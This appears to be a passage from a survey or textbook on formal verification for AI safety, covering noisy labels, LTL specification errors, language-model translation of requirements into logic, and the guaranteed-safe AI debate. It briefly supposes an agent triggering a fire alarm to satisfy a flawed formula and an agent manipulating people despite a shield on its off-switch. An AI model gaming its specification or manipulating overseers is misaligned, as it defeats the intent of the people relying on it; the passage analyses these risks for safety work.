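Model checkers and monitors work with labels, so a proof about "request" covers only what the sensor labels as a request. Noisy labels slow learning, but in verification they can make a valid proof irrelevant to whether the agent meets its goal. If a microphone misses 1% of requests, the chance that it misses at least one in 100 is about 63%. When it misses one, the robot leaves someone without coffee while its monitor detects no violation.

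Tiny errors in the model can have a large effect. In the coffee example, suppose a broken machine has a one-in-a-million chance of being repaired at each step, and orders stay open during the repair. All the pairs then belong to a single closed set, in which the robot returns to "no order" infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the formula rises from 2/3 to 1, although the average wait for a repair is a million steps.

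Claims about finite horizons are less sensitive to errors in the model. If the true risk per step is 0.001 but the model's estimate is 0.0001, the model predicts a 90% chance of safety over 1,000 steps when the real chance is 37%. Over ten steps, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. Claims about shorter horizons are therefore easier to defend, and a monitor like Giacobbe and colleagues' can show when to stop relying on them.

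### Formulas that mean something else

The coffee formula has a fault that doesn't show up in the calculation. Every history that counts as a success ends with a permanently broken machine and nobody asking for coffee. The designer presumably wanted the machine to keep working, but the formula doesn't require this.

Translating ordinary words into LTL causes similar problems. For example, "keep the door closed unless there is a fire alarm" could be translated as G(¬alarm → closed), which requires the door to close again when the alarm stops. It could also be translated as "closed U alarm", which allows the door to stay open forever after the first alarm. "Until" (U) in LTL requires its second part to happen, so this formula is also false if there is never an alarm. An agent that maximised the chance of satisfying it would have a reason to set one off.

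Developers increasingly use language models to write formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system whose formulas were well formed in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8%. With five examples in the prompt, the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an equivalent formula in about 15% of cases. Automatic checks caught few of the mistakes. Of the system's outputs, 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, so at least 58% of all outputs passed these checks but were not equivalent to the intended formula.

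How accurately models translate requirements into logic formulas depends heavily on the task. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models handled most of its requirements well, especially those of the form "if this happens, do that". Other errors persisted, and some formulas looked right but were true under different conditions than the requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested a model on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the relevant propositions but had trouble combining them. One mistake was treating "unless" as a simple negation.

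Some of the errors come from the English descriptions. For *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), human reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the benchmark's descriptions, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Success still fell as the formulas became more complex. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that nobody could work out the meaning of one requirement in another benchmark, even with the answer at hand. The requirement includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

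Matching phrases to propositions is a separate source of error. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that earlier translation systems did well largely because someone had already done the matching for them. Its benchmark supplies example histories with each formula, and such examples are also a sensible way for designers to check their own formulas. A person who can't read LTL can still judge whether a quiet night with no alarm should count as a failure. Given two candidate formulas, a model checker can produce a history that satisfies one and violates the other, and the designer can decide whether that history should count as a success.

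### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of checking for advanced AI. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, which others can check.

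Their main argument is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, while tests cover only the situations that testers create. The model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee holds for a range of possible worlds. People also don't need to understand the AI's internal workings if they can verify what it produces. For example, an AI might design a controller for a power grid, and engineers would install it only if it came with a valid certificate. AI can also help write the models and find the proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

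Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof that an AI's output can't harm anyone would require a model of human biology and behaviour far more accurate than any that exists. Better proof search doesn't remove this objection, because no proof can establish that its own model is accurate.

Defenders can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models of aircraft and bridges, and use safety margins and inspections to compensate. Runtime monitors could also return control to a simpler system when the model stops matching what happens. This is a good answer where the physics is well known, a fallback exists and the safety condition is short. The tilt-rotor aircraft is close to such a case, although its certificate covers only three dimensions and a 95% chance of success. The answer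 is much weaker for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has a reliable model of how people will respond, and a monitor may detect the mismatch only after the harm is done.

Specifying the goal is probably harder than checking it. A verifier can't check a condition like Byrnes's "the humans will remain in control" until someone defines it. A shield could enforce a narrower rule, such as one that forbids the agent from sending commands to its own off-switch, but that rule wouldn't stop it from manipulating people.
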